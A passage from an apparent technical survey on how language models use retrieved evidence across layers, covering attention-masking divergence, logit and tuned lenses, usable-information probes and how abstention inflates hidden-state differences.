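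*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gives some independent support for a late change. It compares prompts about footballers' transfers with and without the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B gives an outdated answer despite having the page, the player's current club ranks higher early in the upper layers, and the outdated club overtakes it in the final ones. But both prompts also include a claim that the player is at the outdated club, so the model may be taking that answer from the prompt instead of from memory.

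### Attention with the evidence masked

Because differences between hidden states build up from layer to layer, Sun and colleagues added a second measure, DiffAttn, which compares where the final prompt token attends with and without the evidence. An attention head gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. Sun and colleagues set the scores of the evidence tokens to $-\infty$, which blocks attention to them and scales up the other weights in proportion. They then take the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original weights $\alpha_{l,h}$ and the masked weights $\hat\alpha_{l,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$, and average over the layer's $H$ heads:

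$$\text{DiffAttn}_l=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{JSD}\left(\alpha_{l,h}\,\|\,\hat\alpha_{l,h}\right)$$

In Llama2-7B, without irrelevant documents, this value is low in the early layers, peaks at layer 21, and then falls by up to about 0.06. Sun and colleagues take the fall as another sign that the late layers use the document less.

If both sets of weights come from the same scores, the value has a simpler meaning. Let $p_j$ be the head's original weight on token $j$, let $E$ be the set of evidence tokens, and let $m$ be the total weight on them, so that $m=\sum_{j\in E}p_j$. The masked weights $q_j$ are then

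$$q_j=0 \ \text{ for } j\in E, \qquad q_j=\frac{p_j}{1-m} \ \text{ for } j\notin E$$

The average of the two distributions is

$$M_j=\frac{p_j}{2} \ \text{ for } j\in E, \qquad M_j=\frac{p_j(2-m)}{2(1-m)} \ \text{ for } j\notin E$$

For the original weights, $p_j/M_j$ is 2 at every evidence token and $2(1-m)/(2-m)$ at every other token. For the masked weights, $q_j/M_j$ is $2/(2-m)$ wherever $q_j$ is not zero. These ratios don't depend on the individual token, so the sums reduce to

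$$\text{JSD}=\frac12\left[m\ln 2+(1-m)\ln\frac{2(1-m)}{2-m}+\ln\frac{2}{2-m}\right]$$

Only $m$ remains. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, some values are:

| Attention on the evidence, $m$ | JSD in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.693 |

On this reading, DiffAttn is a rescaled measure of how much attention the final prompt token gives to the evidence in the ordinary run. It doesn't require a second run and contains no information about how the model behaves without the evidence. Masking the referee's name instead of the evidence would give the same 0.036 for a head that puts a tenth of its attention on that name. Longer evidence spans will also tend to score higher because they have more tokens to attend to.

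The formula also helps interpret the size of the effects. Its slope is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{2-m}{1-m}$, which starts at about 0.35 and increases with $m$. If all heads in a layer behaved alike, the fall of 0.06 after layer 21 would mean that attention to the evidence dropped by at most 17 percentage points. But heads differ, and the rising slope gives extra weight to a head that concentrates on the evidence. In a layer of 32 heads, one head with $m=0.9$ and 31 with $m=0$ give an average of 0.016, while spreading the same total attention evenly over all 32 gives 0.010. Both averages are so small that a single head with most of its attention on the evidence would be easy to overlook, so the values for individual heads are worth keeping.

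### Whether the mask carries through the layers

The derivation assumes that the mask changes the weights only for measurement. Sun and colleagues' notation doesn't make clear whether this is the case. They say that masking preserves the relative weights of the remaining tokens, which fits the assumption. But they write the masked weights as belonging to the modified prompt, from which they have already deleted the evidence. This suggests a separate run in which the evidence is missing from the first layer onward.

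In a separate run without the evidence, the attention scores can change. At layer 1, the scores between the remaining tokens stay the same, apart from any effect of shifted positions if the text is shorter. From layer 2 onward, the tokens after the evidence may carry different vectors, and heads compute their scores from those vectors. A head at layer 25 that doesn't attend to "Real Madrid" could still attend to different tokens because an earlier layer hadn't passed information about the name to later tokens.

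*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) removes a piece of text with a mask whose effect carries through the model's computation. The mask makes the model ignore the text's tokens in all layers and heads, and the paper then measures how the probability of the response changes.

The formula is still useful in this case as a lower bound. Grouping the tokens into two sets, evidence and everything else, can never increase the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The grouped distributions are $(m, 1-m)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the formula above gives their divergence exactly. A head's divergence is therefore at least the value the formula gives for $m$, and any excess comes from the head spreading its remaining attention differently.

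In an invented example, a head gives 0.1 of its attention to "Real Madrid", 0.6 to the first token of the prompt and 0.3 to a sentence about Barcelona. Masking alone changes the last two weights to 0.67 and 0.33, and the divergence is 0.036. If the head instead gives 0.3 to the first token and 0.7 to the sentence about Barcelona in a separate run without the evidence, the divergence is 0.101. About a third of that reflects the missing evidence, and the rest reflects the shift in attention to the sentence about Barcelona.

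The peak at layer 21 therefore has two possible meanings. If the mask is used only to compute the divergence and doesn't affect later layers, layer 21 is where the final prompt token attends most to the evidence. If the mask does affect later layers, layer 21 may instead be where attention changes most because the outputs of earlier layers have changed. Those changes also accumulate across layers, which Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid by comparing attention instead of hidden states. One can distinguish the two cases by computing $m$ for every head on the full prompt and reporting it alongside the divergence.

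### Finding the evidence sentence by attention

If the final token's attention to the evidence is what matters, one can measure it directly and check whether it picks out the right sentence. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, do this to help models answer questions. Their method first runs the prompt just far enough to generate one token. It averages the attention of all heads in each layer, and then averages over the tokens in each sentence of the context, so that long sentences gain no advantage. The score $e_i$ of sentence $s_i$ is the mean of these values over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

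$$e_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\ \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{j\in s_i}a^{(l)}_j$$

Here $a^{(l)}_j$ is layer $l$'s average attention to token $j$, and $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $s_i$. By default, $\mathcal{L}$ contains the layers in the second half of the model. SelfElicit puts text markers around every sentence whose score is at least half the highest score, adds a note to the prompt that the marked sentences are important, and runs the model on the question again.

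Liu and colleagues compared several choices of layers for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, using the dataset's labels for supporting sentences. AUROC is the probability that a supporting sentence scores higher than a non-supporting one, so random scoring would give 0.5. They measured answer correctness by exact match.

| Layers used for the score | AUROC | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.590 | 61.9 |
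| Second quarter | 0.748 | 62.6 |
| Third quarter | 0.917 | 63.6 |
| Last quarter | 0.910 | 63.4 |
| Second half | 0.916 | 64.9 |

The step between the second and third quarters fits Sun and colleagues' finding that attention to the evidence rises around the middle of the model. The last quarter, layers 25 to 32 in a 32-layer model, is harder to reconcile with their account of the late layers, because attention there still separates supporting sentences from the others almost as well as in the quarter before. The two results are compatible, since total attention on the evidence can fall while the evidence still gets more than any other sentence. They also come from different models. If Llama2-7B behaves like Llama-3.1-8B, its late layers still distinguish the evidence from other sentences, even if they attend to it less.

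Choosing better layers improved the answers much less than it improved the search for evidence. Using the second half of the layers instead of the first quarter raised AUROC by 0.33 but exact match by only 3 points. Across six models and four datasets, the default method improved performance by 5.0% to 11.7%. In the main experiment, exact match for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA rose from 58.9% to 68.5%.

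The most important result for locating layers is that the deeper layers attended far more to the evidence than to the rest of the context, even when the model answered incorrectly. One example asks which South Australian city has the suburb that Walter Giffen came from. The model answered "Norwood", which is the suburb, even though its attention in that run had already picked out the sentence stating that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. With markers around that sentence, the model answered "Adelaide".

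### What an attention weight leaves out

Researchers call the vector that an attention weight multiplies the token's *value vector*. How much a token contributes depends on its weight, on the size of its value vector and on whether that vector points in the same direction as the head's total output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine the three. If a head's output is $o$ and token $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and value vector $v_j$, then its contribution is

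$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(o,v_j)$$

The contributions sum to one, but they can be negative or larger than one. Suppose the attention weights from the colon are 0.8 on the first token of the prompt and 0.2 on "Madrid", and both value vectors lie along the same line, at $-0.25$ for the first token and 3 for "Madrid". The output is $0.8\times(-0.25)+0.2\times 3=0.4$, so "Madrid" contributes $0.6/0.4=1.5$ and the first token contributes $-0.2/0.4=-0.5$. Judged by its attention weights alone, this head would have seemed to mostly ignore the club.

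Many heads put a large part of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, and researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors are small and tend to point away from those of other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained only 5.5% of the variance in contributions over all tokens. With the first token excluded, they explained 44.9%, and multiplying them by the directional term raised this to 83.4%. The evidence is almost never the first token, so the 44.9% figure is more relevant here, but it still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

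They also tested the measures by intervention in four models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They set the value vectors of each measure's top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. A good measure should find the tokens whose removal worsens prediction most. Contribution weights did best and plain attention weights did worst. The tests used maths problems and web pages rather than evidence spans, so they don't show how large the gap would be for retrieved documents. The projection may also miss information that matters for a short answer. If a head's output mostly encodes "a football club" and only weakly encodes "Real Madrid", the part that identifies the club may be nearly at right angles to the total, and a token that supplied only this part would get a contribution close to zero.

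Researchers have disagreed for years about whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace showed that changing the attention weights of text classifiers often had little effect on their predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't rule out attention as an explanation altogether. Most of that work used encoder models, which read a whole text at once to classify it, so its results may not apply to models that generate text.

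Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared attention with the effect of removing text in models that generate text. Attention averaged over all heads and layers predicted that effect well in some models and badly in others, including Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Part of the reason is that heads have different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest of three field goals in an American football game, one head at layer 19 attended to the three distances, while heads at layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

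They solved this by learning one coefficient per head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed random parts of the text 32 times, then fitted the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicted the change in the response's probability. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that need dozens of removals for every new prompt. The same approach could improve DiffAttn, which gives every head in a layer equal weight. But a head with a large coefficient may not carry the evidence to the answer, because it may only attend to the same words as the head that does.

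## Reading the evidence out of intermediate layers

Hidden-state similarity and attention can show that information from the passage reaches a layer, but not which information. The change at the colon may encode "Real Madrid", or it may encode only that a sentence in the passage has lost its subject. To tell these apart, one can translate a layer's vectors into words using the model's own output matrix, or train a probe to recover the answer from them. The result then depends on the translation or the probe as well as on the layer.

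### From a sentence to the heads that respond to it

Li and colleagues first measure the effect of the evidence on the whole model and then apply the same measure to its parts. Their method, ARC-JSD, has the model answer with the full context. It then removes one sentence at a time, feeds the model the same answer again, and compares the next-token distributions with and without the sentence at every token of the answer:

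$$\text{JSD}(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{|R|}\text{JSD}\big(P(r_j\mid C,Q)\,\|\,P(r_j\mid C\setminus c_i,Q)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the context, $Q$ the question, $c_i$ the removed sentence, and $r_j$ the $j$-th token of the answer $R$. The method picks the sentence with the highest score as the evidence. Across three question sets and four models, it picked the labelled sentence about 10% more often on average than earlier methods.

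The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether removing a sentence made the answer more or less likely. If a sentence about Barcelona distracts the model, it gets a high score because removing it makes "Real Madrid" more likely. Checking whether the answer's log-probability rose or fell takes no extra runs.

One example uses a Wikipedia passage and the question "How many wings does a mosquito have?" Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, answered "A mosquito has two wings." The method picked the sentence describing mosquitoes as having a slender body, "a pair of wings" and three pairs of legs. Within the answer, "two" had the highest score, which makes sense because most of the other words follow from the question.

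The next step looks for the parts of the model that respond to this sentence. Li and colleagues apply the logit lens to the output $a^{\ell,h}$ of each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and to the output $m^\ell$ of each feed-forward block:

$$P^{\ell,h}_{\text{Attn}}=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\sigma(a^{\ell,h})\big),\qquad P^{\ell}_{\text{MLP}}=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\sigma(m^{\ell})\big)$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix and $\sigma$ is the normalisation that precedes it. They compute each distribution with the full context and again without the top sentence, then sum the divergences over the answer's tokens as before. In most of the question sets and models, the highest-scoring heads were mainly in the higher layers. The highest-scoring feed-forward blocks were in the middle and higher layers.

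For the mosquito question, Li and colleagues also applied the lens to the residual stream just before and after each feed-forward block. Some words appeared in Chinese first and in English a few layers later. The block at layer 23 made "wings" much more probable, and the blocks at layers 26 and 27, the last two, did the same for "two". Li and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the blocks contribute parametric knowledge. But this comparison uses only the full prompt, and a block that turned "a pair" into "two" would produce the same gains. Parametric knowledge would be the better explanation if layer 26 raised the probability of "two" just as much without the evidence sentence.

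If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the median noise, Li and colleagues prefer to report that the model used no evidence rather than name the highest-scoring sentence. The divergence at one token can range from 0 to 1 bit. It reaches about 0.02 when a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and the other tokens keep their relative shares. Because the score adds up the divergence across the answer's tokens, noise alone can push it above the threshold when the answer is long. The threshold can also exclude evidence the model used. For example, if the match report names the winner twice, both sentences can score below 0.02 bits even though the model took its answer from the report.

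### Why the logit lens can misread a layer

Applying the logit lens to a hidden state amounts to skipping all later layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output and the lens side by side. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state and $F_k$ for what each remaining layer adds,

$$\text{output}=\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell+\sum_{k\ge\ell}F_k(h_k)\Big]W_U,\qquad \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

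The lens sets the whole sum to zero, which distorts the reading if the later layers add roughly the same large vector on every prompt, because the model has learned to rely on that vector. Different layers also represent the same information differently, so the direction that stands for "Real" at layer 8 may not be the one that the output matrix converts into "Real". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of early layers that store positional information at right angles to the output matrix, where the lens can't detect it.

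The resulting errors can be large. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older models, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits. So if the lens first ranks "Real" highest at layer 22, the name may have reached the colon several layers earlier in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode as "Real".

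Scoring only a few candidate words avoids part of the problem. *Who Asks, Who Answers* tested shortened versions of Qwen3.5-9B. These rarely ranked the right answer first in the whole vocabulary, so the study scored only eight values from the prompt. On a scale where chance is 0 and the full model is 1, keeping layer 19 raised accuracy from 0 to 0.67. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval accuracy but only 47% of its performance on knowledge questions. In the football prompt, one could track the score of "Real" minus the score of "Inter" on both versions of the passage. Comparing the two would mostly cancel any general bias of the lens toward one of the words.

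Reading a single head or feed-forward block is riskier than reading the whole hidden state, partly because of the normalisation. If $\sigma$ rescales each component's output separately, it removes the output's length. Suppose a head adds $(0.01, 0)$ with the evidence and $(0, 0.01)$ without it, while the residual stream is around $(10, 10)$. After rescaling, the two outputs look as different as $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, so the head gets a high score although it adds almost nothing to the stream.

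The lens also assumes that a component acts directly on the output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that many components act mainly through later ones, or by changing which tokens later heads attend to, and calls direct readings of these components "illusory". In a study of sign errors in mathematics, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that some late heads in Gemma, a Google model, had no direct effect on the score of the wrong sign. Switching them off still changed that score, because they acted through the feed-forward blocks above them.

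The top heads may be in the higher layers partly because of how ARC-JSD measures them. It reads each head only at the answer's tokens and only through its direct effect. In the earlier invented example, the head at layer 12 that copied the club's name to "won" would get no score for doing so, even though the answer couldn't reach the colon without it. The method can therefore find heads that deliver the evidence to the output, but it is likely to miss those that move it earlier.

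*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) also uses direct reading, but only to measure how much each head adds to the score of the correct answer from each position in the prompt. It finds heads that transform what they read instead of copying it, which methods based on attention weights miss. An example would be a head that attends to "pair" and raises the score of "two".

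### What the tuned lens changes

Belrose and colleagues correct the lens by training a small translation for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The vector compensates for what later layers add on average, and the matrix converts the layer's representation into the form that the output matrix uses. Training adjusts both so that the reading matches the model's final prediction on ordinary text. It uses no correct answers, so it doesn't reward the translation for computing things that the model hasn't. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A lens trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of it, so someone studying a chat model may be able to reuse a lens trained on its base model.

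The correction also changes what the reading means, because a tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from the state at one layer. Suppose layer 22 favours "Real" and the last layers replace it with "Barcelona". If the state at layer 22 already contains signs of that reversal, the tuned lens could learn to use them and rank "Barcelona" first. The plain lens would be the better choice for decoding methods that look for a layer whose favoured token is later replaced.

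In early layers, neither the tuned lens nor the plain lens reveals much about a particular name. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), very common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in these layers. Most of the plain lens's top predictions are outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably only because most of the vocabulary is too. The paper tested whether the tuned lens's preference for common tokens came from the lens's training and concluded that it reflected the model.

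Evidence is limited and mixed on whether the choice of lens changes conclusions about layers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes/no questions and found little difference, but it used only one random seed and a few depths. *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens did worse than the plain one on image tokens for three of four models. For one model, the tuned lens helped in the early layers but lowered the share of interpretable tokens by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31. Running both lenses takes little compute, and a boundary between layers that appears with only one of them is probably an artifact of that lens.

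The tuned lens doesn't fix readings of single heads, because Belrose and colleagues fit the translation to whole hidden states. It would add the entire correction $b_\ell$ to one head's output, which is only a small part of the stream. Comparing readings of the stream from before and after a block is safer.

### Usable information

A probe doesn't need the information to be in the form of words. Its usual score is accuracy, which can hide large differences between layers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a finer measure:

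$$I_{\mathcal V}=H_{\mathcal V}(L)-H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid h)$$

$\mathcal V$ is the set of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. $H_{\mathcal V}(L)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the label $L$ using the best predictor in $\mathcal V$ without the hidden state $h$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid h)$ is the average with $h$ as input. The difference is the *usable information*, which measures how much $h$ helps predictors in $\mathcal V$ predict the label.

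Suppose half of the passages name Real Madrid and half name Inter Milan. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is 50% for each club, which has a loss of 1 bit. If a probe at layer 16 assigns the correct club a probability of 0.6 on every prompt, its loss is $-\log_2 0.6\approx 0.74$ bits, so the usable information is $1-0.74=0.26$ bits. If a probe at layer 20 assigns the correct club 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits and the usable information is 0.85 bits. Both probes have an accuracy of 100%.

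The score may rise from 0.26 to 0.85 because more evidence arrives between layers 16 and 20, or because those layers put the club's name into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. Xu and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any new facts. A curve of usable information therefore combines the effects of evidence arriving and of layers processing it.

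In theory, usable information can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore the hidden state, but estimates on test data can be. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the version for a single example, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. If the probe gives the correct club a probability of 0.1, the loss is 3.32 bits and the value for that prompt is −2.32. A negative average usually means that the probe learned accidental features of its training examples and is confidently wrong on new ones.

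### Early probes of supplied facts

*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* used this measure in 2024 on Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages that supported the fact and 100 that supported a false alternative. For one fact, the supporting passages described Mike Flanagan as a film director, and the others described him as a graphic designer. The model read a passage and the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" The paper then used linear probes to predict which kind of passage the model had read from its states at the question's tokens.

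At the question's last token, usable information increased with depth, although in the 70B model it fell in the last few layers. In the lower layers, the probes extracted more information from tokens such as "Mike" and "occupation" than from the rest of the question. In the upper layers, they extracted more from the other tokens, including "Answer" and the colon after it.

The question was the same in both conditions and came after the passage, so the probes could succeed only if attention had moved information from the passage to the question. That information need not be the occupation, because the passages about a film director differ from those about a graphic designer in dozens of words, and a probe could succeed by detecting that the text was about cinema. Replacing only the occupation in otherwise identical passages would be a stricter test.

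The experiment with the laptop password used four random passwords, so the maximum is 2 bits. The study put up to five irrelevant texts between the relevant passage and the question. These are some of the averages at the last token for the 80-layer model, in bits:

| Irrelevant texts | Layers 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45–49 | 50–54 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.95 |
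| 1 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.56 | −0.53 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 0.43 |

The results fit a delay better than the study's conclusion that the model gradually forgets the password in its intermediate layers. With irrelevant texts, the password became readable about ten layers later, but it then became almost as readable as without them, and the model still answered nearly every question correctly. The negative values are due more to the probes than to the model, because the probes had only about 320 training examples for vectors with thousands of entries.

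Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a cleaner label in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 layers, up to 100 pairs of a random ten-digit key and a value from 0 to 9, then asked for the key with a given value. At each layer, a linear probe tried to predict the first digit of the correct key from the state just before the answer. Because the digit is random, the probe can't predict it from the topic of the text or from stored knowledge. The digit is also part of the answer, unlike the position label that Lu and colleagues used.

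For direct questions, such as one asking for the key whose value is 5, accuracy rose in jumps between layers 14 and 20. Attention to the correct pair, relative to the other pairs, peaked between layers 15 and 23. When the question asked for the key whose value is larger than 4 and smaller than 6, the answer was the same, but accuracy began to rise much later, at about the same depth as for a simple arithmetic task. A range of layers found with one kind of question may therefore not apply to another, even if the evidence and the answer don't change.

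In a third task, three keys matched and the model had to list them all. Before the model wrote the first key, the probe could read that key's digit well, but not those of the second and third. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the keys one at a time. So a probe at the final prompt token will miss most of the evidence for an answer with several parts.

### A probe for deciding whether to answer

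Newer work probes for what the model should do with the documents. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, built 7,173 prompts of five documents each, whose documents contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. They replaced names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. For each of 16 models, they trained two linear probes at every layer to tell the three cases apart, one on the state of the last prompt token and one on the feed-forward output. They kept the layer and type of vector that did best on a validation set.

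Test accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, where chance is 0.33. Hidden states worked better than feed-forward outputs or attention features in almost every model. The best layers were mostly in the middle or upper middle, with some exceptions:

| Model | Where the probes did best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 16 models | Middle to upper middle | up to 0.91 |
| OLMo-2-1B, base and three fine-tuned versions | A similar range in all four | 0.75–0.78 |
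| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | Earlier than in any other model | 0.69 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Unusually early | 0.90 |
| Falcon3-7B-1.58bit | Middle for hidden states, very early for attention features | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy varies strongly from layer to layer | 0.88 |

Which layer scores highest matters less than it may seem from the table. For Granite, a probe on one layer and a probe on the hidden states of all layers together both had a validation accuracy of 0.90. If many layers contain the same information, small random differences can decide which one scores highest. The results also depend on the prompt, since accuracy fell when the question came before the documents.

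Huq and colleagues compared the probes with classifiers that see only the text. One based on word frequencies scored 0.356, and a model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored 0.369. These results rule out simple cues in the wording, but the probes may still be detecting that two documents are nearly identical, rather than that they conflict. In the conflicting prompts, two of the five documents differ only in the answer. A program that measured how similar the documents are to one another could probably identify these prompts from that similarity alone, but a classifier that counts words in the combined text can't make that comparison.

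Results on other data only partly settle this. The probes of four models were tested without further training on RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples. Their accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92, but their F1 score averaged over the classes was only 0.63 to 0.65, which suggests they did much worse on the rarer class. RAGTruth also has no labels for conflicting documents, so it can't be used to test for the shortcut.

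### Showing that a probe reads the evidence

Kong and Li's design is better for ruling out shortcuts. The two prompts in each of their 49 pairs contain the same evidence but ask about different claims. For example, one group of schools receives a teaching programme and another doesn't, and sixth-grade maths results in both groups followed similar trends beforehand. The similar trends support a later comparison of sixth-grade results but have no bearing on ninth-grade results. A linear probe has to label the evidence as favourable for the first claim and as addressing the wrong target for the second. A pair counts as correct only if both labels are right, so recognising that the evidence sounds favourable isn't enough.

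They trained the probe on separate examples and then repeated the training and the test with parts of the prompt missing. For Qwen2.5-7B the results were:

| Input | Balanced accuracy | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.659 | 21 of 49 |
| Evidence replaced by an omission marker | 0.320 | 0 |
| Evidence only | 0.498 | 0 |
| Full prompt, but no training examples of the same kind of evidence | 0.673 | 21 of 49 |

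Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each label, and here chance is about 0.33. Without the evidence, the probe did no better than chance, so it couldn't predict the label from the question and background alone. With the evidence alone it scored 0.498, so the wording of the evidence carries some information about the label. The zero for pairs in that row was inevitable, because without the claims the two prompts in a pair are identical and no probe could label them differently. The probe did better on the full prompt than on either partial one, so it must be reading something that depends on the evidence and the question together.

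Three classifiers that saw only the text got at most four pairs right. Another classifier, trained on the model's scores for the four answer options, got eight, so the hidden state contained information that those scores didn't. Kong and Li claim only that the label can be read from the hidden state.

They chose a single layer in advance, the second to last. This avoids picking the best of many layers by luck, but it can't show where the information first appears. Running the same three inputs at every layer would show this. The first layer where the probe does clearly better with the full prompt than with either partial one would be the earliest point at which it can read how the evidence bears on the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a measure that fits this comparison, conditional usable information, which counts only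 what a hidden state adds to another variable. With the question as that variable, the measure would leave out everything a predictor could get from the question alone.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with the *control task*, which replaces the real labels with random ones. For example, one could assign each club a random colour and train a probe to predict the colour from the hidden state. If the probe predicts the colours on new prompts with the same clubs almost as accurately as it predicts the real labels, it is flexible enough to learn arbitrary associations, and its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Shuffling the label of every prompt separately is a weaker test, because it leaves nothing to learn and any probe should score at chance on new prompts. Huq and colleagues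 got 0.332 on this test, which is chance level and mainly shows that no labels leaked into the test.

Text baselines are most useful when the label describes a relation, as in Kong and Li's pairs. If the label is just the club's name, a word search of the passage always finds it, so no probe can do better. In that case, it matters where the probe reads. If it succeeds at the colon, attention must have moved information there. A probe on the passage, or on a question that contains the answer, can succeed without this. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), a probe for extracting a source's name from a search query worked better in the first layers than in the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the name being in the query's text.

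The layer at which a probe starts to succeed depends on which layers are tested and what counts as success. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) first defined the onset as the earliest of five depths at which a probe's AUROC reached 0.65. In a 32-layer model those depths are eight layers apart, and a single chance success can set the onset. The study therefore repeated the measurement at 21 depths and required two successes in a row. The same rule would suit evidence probes, with the threshold set from the control removals or the evidence-omitted prompts. Even a well-measured onset is a poor guide to the best place to intervene. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested, the layer where a probe performed best was not the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

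## Why a difference between hidden states can mislead

Hidden states with and without the evidence can differ strongly at a layer that doesn't use the evidence, because a switch from answering to refusing can move the state further than the evidence does. They can also seem to differ little at a layer that does use it, because a difference of constant size can look smaller at each successive layer as the rest of the vector grows.

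### Large differences that come from refusing

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested how far different kinds of document move the hidden state of the final prompt token. They used Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, with 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without a document, and as hard otherwise. They retrieved 20 documents per question, and GPT-5 sorted these into relevant documents, which contain or support the answer, and distracting ones, which are on topic but don't help. Random documents came from the search results for a different question. In the main experiment, each prompt contained one document or none.

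A relevant document adds the most useful information, so one might expect it to move the state most. In fact, random documents moved the last layer's state furthest from the no-document state, and relevant documents moved it little. The movement went with abstention, meaning a reply that the question can't be answered. The less similar the states with and without the document were, the more often the model abstained. These are the results for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

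| Document | Questions | Abstains before tuning (%) | Abstains after tuning (%) | Correct after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Easy | 3.4 | 3.1 | 90.4 |
| Relevant | Hard | 11.9 | 7.0 | 65.2 |
| Distracting | Easy | 4.7 | 61.8 | 8.5 |
| Distracting | Hard | 12.8 | 74.2 | 0.7 |
| Random | Easy | 3.8 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| Random | Hard | 19.0 | 98.1 | 0 |

Before tuning, the random documents barely changed the hidden state, and Gemma still answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly. The large difference after tuning therefore mostly reflects a switch to refusing, since the documents didn't contain the answers. The effect was weaker in Llama 4, which abstained on 58.8% of easy and 79.2% of hard TriviaQA questions when given a random document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work on six models in which adding a passage, relevant or not, displaced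 the remembered answer in over 60% of cases.

Deleting the evidence can cause the same switch, because a match report without the winning club's name resembles a distracting document. Replacing the club's name instead of deleting it corrects for this, but deleting the referee's name as a control does not, because that leaves the answer in place and gives the model no reason to refuse.

In Yeh and Li's plots of four layers of Llama 4, the document types also separated at different depths. At layer 12, prompts with relevant, distracting and random documents largely overlapped. By layer 23, the prompts with random documents formed their own cluster. Those with relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and didn't separate fully even at the last layer. The split at layer 23 requires only a difference in topic between question and document. The later separation of relevant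 from distracting documents is closer to what evidence removal tests, because the full and edited match reports are about the same final.

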